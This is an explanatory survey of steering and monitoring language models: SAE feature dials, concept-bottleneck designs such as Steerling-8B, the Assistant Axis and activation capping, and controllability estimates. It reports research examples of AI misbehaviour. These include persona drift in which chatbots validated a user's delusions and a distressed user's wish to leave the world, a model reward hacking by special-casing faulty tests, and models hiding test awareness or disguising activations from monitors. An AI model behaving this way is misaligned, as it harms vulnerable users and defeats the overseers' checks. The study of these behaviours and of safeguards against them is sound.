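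Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they predicted that a post had a given tag if the feature was active on a large enough share of its words, and compared the predictions with the real tags. For example, if they predicted "baseball" for 80 posts, 60 of them correctly, and 100 posts had that tag, the feature's precision was 75% and its recall was 60%. They combined precision and recall into one score, adjusted for how common each tag is, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

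With these labels, features steered about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, but still not as well as prompting. Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of concepts, since popular topics with clear names are easier to steer towards, and prompting scores rose too. But the features nearly caught up with prompting at getting the concept into the answer. This suggests that better labels did help, and that the remaining gap is mostly in how well the model writes and follows instructions while being steered. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

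*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. A dictionary often splits one concept into several similar features, so turning up only one of them leaves out part of the concept. Adding the similar features may help. A single dial would then adjust a group of features.

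Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, try to predict, before running the model, how hard a feature will be to steer, based on how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's direction. The method's rankings of features by the strength they needed scored from 0.61 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. In one model, Qwen3-8B, it could predict whether a feature would respond but not how much strength it would take, and in deep layers the predictions got worse. The method might help a designer set the range of each dial, but it couldn't replace testing.

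### Ember and Neuronpedia

Ember was a Goodfire service that let programmers search for features in open models and change them. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, a November 2024 post, promoted such dials to potential customers. Goodfire said that steering could adjust a model by degrees, while prompts offer only an either-or choice, and called it "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". In one example, a company with ten groups of customers adjusts features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts.

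These are a vendor's claims, and the post's main evidence for them is a chart of response lengths at different strengths and a screenshot of a chatbot discussing consciousness. Goodfire also wrote that prompting alone could not support several uses, including sliders for how an assistant communicates. Panigrahi and August later built such a slider using only a prompt, although its steps were uneven. Elsewhere in the post, Goodfire cautioned that developers would still need a carefully written prompt and that features cannot give a model new knowledge.

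Another of its examples is a customer service chatbot that offers bigger discounts when it detects that a customer is angry. This would be easy to sell to a company, but it rewards people for being rude and charges polite customers more. Customers would also have no dial to adjust the chatbot themselves.

With Goodfire's Auto Steer function, programmers could type a goal, such as "be funny", instead of searching for features. The software generated examples with and without that behaviour, found features that distinguished the two groups, and calculated how much to adjust each one. In January 2025, an independent tester compared Auto Steer with prompting on two Llama models, using ten goals and 30 prompts for each. A language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the requested behaviour.

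Auto Steer reduced coherence by about 0.6 points, and simply prompting the model generally produced the behaviour at least as well without that loss. When the goal was creativity, a story about a magical forest became a string of words that kept repeating "ideas". Combining Auto Steer with a prompt produced the strongest behaviour, but the text was still less coherent than with the prompt alone. In the larger model, letting another language model choose three features from a list of ten worked better than Auto Steer. The numbers are only a rough guide, because this was a week-long project with one automatic judge and Goodfire updated its software afterwards. However, they agree with the results of AxBench, which used different models and features.

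In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its post saying that it had deprecated its sparse autoencoder demo and API. The notice doesn't mention Ember by name but almost certainly covers it, so Ember is now a poor choice for new products.

Neuronpedia, which dates from 2023, is an online catalogue of features from open models, with labels and examples of the texts that activate each feature. It has also hosted a demonstration of limits on how far a chatbot's persona can drift. Researchers use it as a shared reference. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from it, and Arad and colleagues used its stored examples. Jørgensen and Hansen used its labels as a baseline in a May 2026 paper, so the catalogue seems to have outlasted Ember. Visitors see the same automatic labels that weakened the features' scores on AxBench.

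### Choosing among millions of dials

Reading the labels of the 12 million active features in Anthropic's largest dictionary, at one per second without a break, would take more than four months. Searching is faster, but it matches words in the labels, which mostly describe what activates a feature. A search for "immigration" would have missed the abortion feature, which had over five times the effect on the model's answers. The choice of features also depends on which dictionary a tool uses, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, as Jørgensen and Hansen's sources show.

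A 2025 design study, *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, examined this problem from the perspective of non-technical users. It found that existing interfaces favored flexibility over ease of use and overwhelmed people with too many features. It also describes a "blank slate problem", in which people face an empty screen and don't know where to begin. DimSteer's users had less trouble with this because it offered at most three sliders, chosen to suit the text they were working on.

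The designers built a simpler interface on top of Ember, for the model Llama 3.1 8B. It has fewer controls and shows responses for comparison, so that people can learn what a feature does from its effects rather than from its label. This is a sensible way to deal with unreliable labels, but a few comparisons can't reveal a side effect on a topic the user never asks about. The interface probably also no longer has a working model behind it, because Goodfire withdrew its API, though the interface's code is public.

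In user tests, the most valuable use for lay people was creating personas, versions of a chatbot suited to particular purposes. A designer can prepare a small set of features for a tutor or a travel guide and hide the rest of the dictionary. But a persona may require moving several features at once. Anthropic's 29 tests moved one feature at a time, and Arad and colleagues describe how features combine or interfere with each other as an open question. The designer would therefore have to test the whole combination, even if every dial works well alone.

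## Steerling-8B and concept bottlenecks: models built with named controls

A feature dial gets its name only after training. For a concept bottleneck model, developers instead choose a set of named concepts first, then train the model to predict those concepts from the input and the answer from the concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, applies a looser version of this idea to about 33,000 named concepts.

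### Correcting one finding on an X-ray

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to grade the severity of knee arthritis. Their general formula is

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the X-ray, g turns it into concept scores, and f turns those scores into a grade ŷ between 0 and 3. Radiologists already use the ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade knees. Unlike a GAM, which needs a table of such values as input, this model computes them from the image.

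Suppose f were a simple sum (the researchers used a small neural network):

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × (bone spurs) + 0.5 × (narrowing)

The model gives an X-ray a score of 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, which produces a grade of 1.9. The radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. The software runs f again and the grade falls to 0.7, which changes the diagnosis from moderate to mild. This is steering, so the correction doesn't carry over to the next patient's X-ray.

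The correction changes the model's prediction about the knee, but does not show what treatment would do. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

To test how much corrections help, the researchers replaced predicted scores with the dataset's labels. Correcting only two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No clinician took part, and the software always corrected the concepts in the same order. Most of the labels came from a single radiologist, so one radiologist working with the model could plausibly do better than either alone. But a radiologist in a clinic would overlook some wrong scores and change some correct ones.

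They also trained models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Corrections helped there too, but it took several to make a large difference. This test was more favourable to corrections because every bird of a species had the same labels, so a "corrected" wing colour was the usual colour for the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different.

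### When a true correction makes the answer worse

The two halves of a bottleneck model can learn separately, with f learning from the true concept labels. They can also learn together, by minimising

loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, training favours whatever concept scores give the best answers, even if the scores no longer match the concepts they are named after. In a knee model trained with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted scores with the true ones slightly increased the error.

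Leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name doesn't describe, can cause this. Suppose joint training produces a spur score of 0.6 for knees with mild arthritis and 0.8 for knees with severe arthritis, and f computes 10 × score − 5. The resulting grades, 1 and 3, are correct. But if a radiologist sees a spur and confirms it by entering 1, the grade becomes 5, on a scale that ends at 3. Her entry is correct about the spur, but it overwrites the decimals that encoded severity.

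Leakage also makes it hard to remove a concept. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a technical report on Steerling-8B, gives the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. A person who turned down "sports" would unknowingly change how the model handles gender, too. Someone who wanted to stop the model from using gender would have no reason to look under "sports".

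Training the halves separately removes the incentive for leakage, since f never learns to read anything but true labels. Of the three training methods that Koh and colleagues compared, it gave the lowest error on the knees once all ten concepts were corrected. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than joint training:

| Model | Knee grade (typical error) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
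| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, halves trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, halves trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The choice between training the two halves separately and training them together depends on whether anyone will correct the scores. A hospital where radiologists check every score should prefer separate training, but one that only wants the grade might as well train the halves together.

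The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, probably because radiologists define the grade by those same concepts. It did reduce accuracy on the bird photographs, perhaps because the 112 attributes leave out something useful. Leaving out information can also help, though. When the researchers paired each species with a background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48.2%.

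### How Steerling-8B sorts its state into concepts

Nobody can list every concept that matters in English the way a radiologist can list what matters in a knee. Guide Labs therefore gave Steerling-8B a very large list and left room in the model for concepts the list missed. All the figures for Steerling-8B here come from the company, and independent tests are hard to find.

Guide Labs built the list of concepts with a pipeline called Atlas, which extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into some 33,000 concepts, and used those concepts to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. To test whether the concepts made sense to people, the company showed annotators the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. Annotators recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, they also rated how well names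 fit, without knowing whether Atlas or a person had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order, before moving on to the next block. Just before it chooses words, a concept module splits its internal state h into three parts:

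h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns on its own during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

The model's last step converts its state into word scores using a weighted sum, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a word's score. If "tenancy law" adds 4 to the score of "landlord" at full activation, it adds 2 at an activation of 0.5, and deleting that contribution lowers the score by 2.

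However, ε contains everything that k and u miss, so the three parts always add up to the original state. No information has to pass through a named concept, so this isn't a bottleneck in the way the knee model is. Randomly dropping ε during training only discourages the model from relying on it.

### Adding, removing and combining concepts

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a post for Guide Labs, starts with the prompt "Things to know before you start". Without steering, the model continues with advice on installing games on a Mac. Nguyen then steers the model towards five other subjects using the same prompt.

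To inject a concept, the software scales its direction e to length 1 and adds it to the state at every blank position, from a chosen layer onwards. The technical report sets the strength by

γ = τ / peak

where peak is the most that e can raise any word's score and τ is a fixed target. If τ is 10, a direction with a peak of 0.5 gets a strength of 20, and one with a peak of 2 gets a strength of 5. This gives all the concepts a common unit, though it measures word scores and not how strong the effect seems to a reader.

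To combine concepts, the software adds their directions and then scales the sum to length 1. The concepts therefore share a single steering vector of fixed length, and those with longer directions contribute more to it.

Removing a concept is harder than turning its dial to a negative number. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but unrelated words that pointed the opposite way, such as "problem", became more likely. The software now combines a negative push with a rule that only lowers scores:

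new score = old score − s × max(0, a)

Here a is how much the concept raises a word's score, and s is the strength of suppression. With s = 2, a word with a = 3 loses 6 points. A word with a = −1 keeps its score, whereas plain subtraction would raise it by 2. The rule works on words, so suppressing "tenancy law" might also make "deposit" less likely in a sentence about a bank.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes that developers fix harmful behaviour by tracing a bad output to the concepts behind it, then suppressing those concepts while the model runs. In one example, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. Suppression could save a company a round of retraining, but it protects people only from users of that company's service, because the weights are public and anyone who runs their own copy can leave the suppression off.

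### A named direction still had to learn to steer

In Nguyen's test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, a language model graded the texts from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

The June report includes one, but it covers 72 randomly chosen concepts and uses a different protocol, so its scores aren't comparable with the February ones. The first three rows describe the model at the end of its main training run, and the last row describes it after a shorter second run. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

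| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the second run | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly they were injected. Guide Labs concluded that the model had not learned to respond to injected concepts because its training had not included any. Naming a concept and including it in the calculation was evidently not enough to make it a working control.

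The second run therefore included four short phases of steering practice. The software injected a concept, and training rewarded the model for activating it and for producing its characteristic words. In a smaller experiment that changed only this, the practice mainly improved how well the model wrote while being steered. The quality score rose from 0.989 to 1.139, and the concept score rose from 1.208 to 1.244.

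Even so, steering did not overtake prompting. The prompting score of 1.156 was measured before the second run, which improved the model generally and may also have improved its response to prompts. Steering fell short on quality, as it did with feature dials.

The combined scores also somewhat overstate how well steering works, because they are calculated from averages. Suppose half the texts score 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half score the reverse. Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1, even though every text is useless. When Guide Labs calculated a combined score for each text and then averaged them, the final model scored 0.963 instead of 1.148.

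### What passes outside the names

Guide Labs relies on the 100,000 unnamed concepts to cover concepts that nobody thought to put on the fixed list. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that some of them stand for British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters, and the word "you" in six languages. People had to name these concepts after training, so the labels can be wrong in the same ways as those of sparse autoencoder features.

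The unnamed concepts also complicate the company's main evidence that the model relies on its concepts. At release, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) put the concept module's share of the contributions to each token at over 84%. The June report gives 87.6% and the formula:

share = (|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |ε|)

Each letter stands for that part's contribution to a word's score. If the named concepts contribute 2, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the share is 8/9, or 89%, although the named concepts account for only 22%. A high share therefore doesn't mean that most of the model's behaviour comes from concepts a user can look up by name.

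Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks, which supports its claim that the residual contributes little. But the company kept the residual in its design because leaving it out from the start lowered accuracy in experiments with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%.

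A reader on the GreaterWrong forum raised a more basic objection in a post also called *Steerling-8B*, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design addresses this objection for word choice, because each concept's contribution is part of the sum that sets a word's score. But the module comes after all the layers that do the earlier processing. When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the top concepts behind part of the reply included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the reply's topic but explain very little about why the model advised caution. Guide Labs likewise write that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

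Leakage also remains possible. Early in training, the software fed the true concept labels forward in place of the model's predictions, much as separate training does in the knee model. It later phased this out because a model in use has no true labels. To check that the names still fitted, Guide Labs had a language model compare each name with the words its direction makes more likely, and the average rating stayed at about 3.8 out of 5. This check would catch a "sports" direction that promotes words about cooking, but it would miss a "sports" activation that runs slightly higher when the text is about men, which is the kind of leakage in the company's own example.

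Outsiders can look for such patterns in the published weights. The claims about how the concepts formed are harder to check, because the Python package Guide Labs released with the weights contains no training code.

### Does the structure make the model worse?

Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 49.3 for DeepSeek 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. All these models are small and well behind current chatbots. Guide Labs point out that the other models used two to 16 times as much computing power, and conclude that making a model interpretable does not make it less capable.

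This comparison can't settle the question, because the models differ in data and design as well as in computing power. Guide Labs also traced some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to mistakes unrelated to concepts, such as blanking out too much of the text late in training and including too little mathematics and code. After Guide Labs corrected these mistakes in the second run, the model's MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 46.4.

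A better test is to train the same model with and without the concept module. Guide Labs did this at a range of small sizes, for both diffusion models and ordinary models that generate text from left to right. They report that the module adds a small overhead that stays constant as the model grows. The module's share of the parameters does shrink, from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

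The largest of these paired runs used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computing power, so the claim about bigger models is an extrapolation. In the one check at full size, the loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 forecast from the small models. The late blanking may explain that gap, or the concepts may raise the loss a little more at scale than expected from the small runs. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module would show which, but it would take another three weeks on 320 processors.

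## The Assistant Axis: keeping a chatbot within its usual persona

The Assistant Axis is a direction in a language model's activations that shows how close the model is to its usual character, a helpful assistant. A technique called activation capping uses this direction to stop a chatbot from slipping into another character. It steers the model as the style sliders do, but for safety instead of taste, and it runs automatically.

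### What persona drift looks like

A language model first learns to predict text by every kind of writer and character. Further training teaches it to write as one character, the assistant. In persona drift, the model slips out of that character into harmful or bizarre behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user insisted that the chatbot Qwen 3 32B was becoming conscious. The model hedged at first, but after the user mentioned worried relatives, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real."

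To find out which conversations cause drift, the researchers had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 of these on each of four subjects with Qwen, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B. All three models stayed close to the assistant character in coding conversations but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that models drift mainly because the conversation drifts, and that they can return to the assistant persona. In one test, Qwen was prompted to play a broker who helps with insider trading. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the model's activations were back in the assistant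 range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

### Finding the direction

Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each one. A second language model checked how fully each answer expressed the role. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't express it well enough and averaged the activations for the rest. They also averaged the activations for the same questions when the model answered as itself. The axis is

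v = average for the default assistant − average for the fully played roles

This is the same kind of subtraction that produces a formality vector, but with hundreds of characters on one side. Subtraction yields a direction whether or not that direction is important in the model, so the researchers also used principal component analysis, the method behind DimSteer's sliders, to find the direction in which the roles differed most. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, bards and ghosts at the other, and the default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models, which is good evidence that the axis captures a major difference between characters.

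When steered away from the assistant end of the axis and asked to be an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis measures distance from the assistant persona, not harm. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies at the assistant end were very rarely harmful. A position far from that end is therefore a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

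### A limit instead of a constant push

Constant steering adds the same amount to every activation, including those that need no correction. Activation capping first takes a reading and acts only if the reading is below a threshold τ:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and h · v is the reading. The cap raises readings below τ to τ and leaves higher ones unchanged, so it is a floor despite its name.

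Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 5. For activations of (2, 1), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which is 3 too low. The software adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (3.8, 3.4), and the new reading is 5. The table compares this rule with constant steering at a strength of 3:

| Reading before | After constant steering | After capping |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

Constant steering pushes the first reading, which needed no correction, well above its normal level and leaves the last one too low. Capping avoids both problems, but how well it works depends on the threshold.

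Lu and colleagues took readings from 912,000 sample answers, some by the default assistant and some in other roles, and tried four thresholds for the cap. The 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the readings fall below, gave the best compromise between safety and ability. They note that this is roughly the average reading for ordinary assistant replies. The cap therefore probably makes small changes to many normal replies as well as large changes to drifted ones. The cap also had to act on several layers at once, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

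### Fewer harmful replies

In the main test, models received 1,100 prompts to play a character who would help with something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, which helped run the research, reports roughly 50% in its summary. The results cover Qwen and Llama but not Gemma.

Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. If capping reduced that rate by 60%, they would still work roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Capping is useful as one safeguard among several, but someone who can try repeatedly would soon get through.

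The researchers also tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Scores stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. However, the researchers used these same tests to choose the threshold and the layers, so new tests might show a small loss. They also compared settings by adding up the changes across the four tests, so a gain in one could hide a loss in another.

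None of the four tests covers fiction, where a loss seems most likely. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar direction as a measuring scale, also found that features associated with narrative push a model towards role-play personas. It suggests that models may distinguish the assistant from other characters partly through the same mechanisms that distinguish it from stories. A cap could therefore make a chatbot safer but also make the villains it writes less interesting.

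To see the effect on longer conversations, Lu and colleagues replayed users' messages with capping switched on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. In another conversation, Llama had supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The researchers don't claim these replies were the best possible. The replays also can't show how a person would have responded to the different answers, because the users' messages were fixed.

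The main results compare capping with no intervention, so they don't show whether a written reminder would work as well. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a reminder of about 78 tokens in long coding sessions, where persona drift can also occur. The reminder told the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it an example of the required format. On four other formats, the reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but a message with the same structure and no mention of a persona worked equally well, so the statement about identity evidently didn't cause the improvement. Tests of capping could use a similar control, such as a cap along an unrelated direction.

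### Two chats side by side

Neuronpedia's public demonstration *Assistant Axis* (2026) lets visitors compare the default Llama 3.3 70B with a capped version. The two chats appear side by side, with a scale running from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or start their own. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues invite people to try to break the capped model, which they describe as "not unbreakable", and to share the results (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026).

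The demonstration is a good way to inspect an intervention but a poor way to adjust one, because visitors choose the messages but seem to have no control over the threshold, the layers or the direction. They can't find out, for example, whether a slightly lower threshold would allow a better ghost story without also allowing the reply about tax fraud.

The side-by-side view makes side effects easier to spot than in TalkTuner, because the uncapped reply is on the same screen. As with TalkTuner, a careful visitor would repeat each comparison several times.

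### Monitoring traits and testing explanations

The Assistant Axis cannot distinguish flattery from cruelty, since both may register only as distance from the assistant. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, measure separate traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a plain-language description of the trait to start. Software uses that description to collect contrasting activations and builds the vector by the usual subtraction.

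Besides steering a model, the vectors can measure its traits, as they do in Neural Transparency's sunburst display. Lu and colleagues also describe using them to check whether further training has accidentally changed a model's character. For instance, a developer who trains a chatbot on customer service transcripts could compare its sycophancy readings before and after. The original researchers also proposed steering during training to prevent such changes, which might make it unnecessary to correct every reply later.

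A gauge shows that a trait is present but not how the model arrives at a particular answer. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* helps researchers investigate that by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led from the prompt to the next word. In one example, the small model Gemma 2 2B has to complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might reach Austin by first identifying Texas and then looking up its capital, or it might simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

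The researcher can test the first explanation by changing the step it depends on. To do this, the researcher pins a node in the graph and clicks "Steer", as described in the documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. If the graph contains a node for Texas, and turning it down makes "Austin" much less likely, the model probably used that step. If nothing changes, the explanation is probably wrong or the model has another way to reach the answer.

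This is closer to direct manipulation than capping, because the researcher chooses a visible object, changes it and checks the result. But each test covers one prompt, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs reveal a model's steps only "partially". A successful test on the Dallas prompt is weak evidence about how the model handles other capitals, let alone requests for dangerous information.

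*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) notes that production systems already use simple probes on activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime. Huang and colleagues describe interfaces that translate activations into ordinary language, which safety auditors use to look for hidden motives or signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Evaluators could then use steering to test whether that recognition affects the model's behaviour. If they suppress it and the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to being tested. They would need to rule out damage from the steering itself, for example by applying an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

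### Normal in English, abnormal in Swahili

A cap is limited by how well it defines normal behaviour. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the search for the axis in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B. They compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two separate attempts in English had a similarity of 0.969. The other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

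Noise probably doesn't explain the Swahili result, because two attempts in that language agreed at 0.886. But software translated all the prompts and no human checked them, so poor translations may explain some of the gap.

The researchers also compared the model's ordinary state in each language with the cap that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Only English was above the threshold, so in the other 30 languages the cap would alter the model's average default state. The changes would be largest in languages with little text on the web. A Swahili speaker asking for advice about friendship could therefore get a heavily steered reply to a question that would get an almost untouched reply in English.

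It isn't clear that the Swahili reply would be worse, because Yoo and colleagues measured how far the cap would move the activations but didn't compare capped and uncapped replies. In a separate test of constant steering, using a harmful role-play prompt in nine languages, pushing towards the assistant reduced the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. The English axis worked almost as well as each language's own, and the reliable differences were about two percentage points. The direction may therefore carry over reasonably well even if the threshold doesn't, so setting a separate threshold for each language would be a sensible precaution.

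### Can a cap stop a model from cheating?

The harmful replies in Lu and colleagues' tests mostly involved a change of character, but a model can also misbehave while sounding exactly like a competent assistant. Meek and colleagues studied reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They gave the model Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated on 27% of the problems, for example by writing special answers for the faulty cases.

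The Assistant Axis might well miss this, since coding is one of the activities that keep models closest to the assistant end. Meek and colleagues therefore built new directions, one of them by comparing passages where the model decided to cheat with passages where it decided not to. This time the cap was a ceiling, lowering any reading that rose too far towards cheating.

Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less, without significantly changing how many normal problems the model solved. Putting rules against reward hacking in the prompt did about as well, reducing cheating to 2%. Constant steering with a vector trained directly on examples did best. It reduced cheating to 0% and raised the share of normal problems solved from 75% to 82%. Capping changes the activations less, but that gave it no performance advantage in this test.

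The case for capping over written rules is that a model may lose track of its instructions in a very long session, and a hostile prompt may undo them. Meek and colleagues raise both concerns, which are reasonable, but the main comparison doesn't show that capping lasts longer than written rules.

The directions also reduced reward hacking on ordinary language tasks, but only after the researchers adjusted the thresholds using 91 of their 400 examples from those tasks. Adjusting them is much less work than building a new direction, but it requires examples of the misbehaviour, which a developer won't have for a kind of cheating that nobody has seen yet.

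Monitor readings for cheating were especially volatile just before the model cheated, so the highest reading may be a better warning than the average. The graphs of persona drift average the readings over a whole turn, which could hide a brief spike. Meek and colleagues also warn against using such monitors as a training target, because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. They tested only one model and left models trained to deceive for future work.

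### Who sets the limit?

With activation capping, researchers choose the examples, direction, layers and threshold before the conversation starts. Software then applies the rule to every token, with no further human decisions. TalkTuner's users decide which correction to make and when to remove it, whereas someone talking to a capped chatbot may not know that a cap exists.

An automatic rule is better for some of these cases. A user who believes they have awakened a conscious machine is unlikely to turn up a slider that makes it more sceptical, and a person who wants help with a crime would turn the safeguard off. But a novelist writing a menacing narrator has a good reason to relax the cap. A company could allow this for fiction and keep the cap elsewhere, though it would have to prevent people from presenting harmful requests as stories.

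The rule also preserves whatever character the developer has trained. If the default assistant is too quick to agree with people, keeping it near its default won't correct that. Lu and colleagues therefore treat building a good persona and keeping a model close to it as separate tasks. Neither a user nor an outside auditor can tell from a steady reading whether the persona is good.

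## When does an interface give real control?

Real control requires a setting that produces the result the user wants, and the user must be able to find it. The label should also describe the change accurately, and someone who understands the consequences should be responsible for them. A tool can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a slider can move smoothly, change the model and please its user without letting the user decide what the model does.

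### Which outputs can a control reach?

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow their method from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots. They argue that researchers working on prompting and steering take for granted that some input produces the desired output, that this works from any starting point, and that the output matches the request.

To test these assumptions, they treat a conversation as a process in which a person supplies an input, the model responds, and a program scores the response. The reachable set for a starting text contains every score that some input can produce from that text. The controllable set contains the scores reachable from every starting text. The α-controllable set is looser and contains the scores reachable from all but a share α of starting texts.

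In the paper's example, a conversation starts with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing, and the user then asks for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. Suppose only the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are reachable from three of the four openings. If α is 25%, those lengths make up the α-controllable set, and a length slider marked from 1 to 10 would have only four dependable positions.

Nobody can try every possible input, so the software estimates the reachable set from random ones. It divides the scores into N bins and ignores any bin that a random input hits with a probability below p. To find all the others with a confidence of 1 − δ, it needs at least N samples and at least

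m = log(δ / N) / log(1 − p)

The chance that m samples all miss a bin of probability p is (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. With 10 bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 samples are enough. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works.

The software then repeats this for k starting texts and keeps only the scores that all of them reached. The number of starting texts must be at least

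k = log(ε × δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much of the estimated set may be wrong and δ′ is the risk of exceeding that limit. With α at 10% and the other two at 5%, k is 57. The confidence levels multiply, so 95% confidence in each of the 57 reachable sets would leave only about 5% overall. Raising it to 99.95% for each set gives about 92% overall but takes 194 samples per starting text, or roughly 11,000 conversations.

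This guarantee is more useful when a model passes than when it fails. Cheng and colleagues write that the estimate cannot leave out a controllable score, but their example seems to contradict this. If the software sampled all four openings, it would drop any length that "Hi" could not reach, even though α allows one failure in four. Missing scores may also be reachable with an unusual prompt that was not in the random sample.

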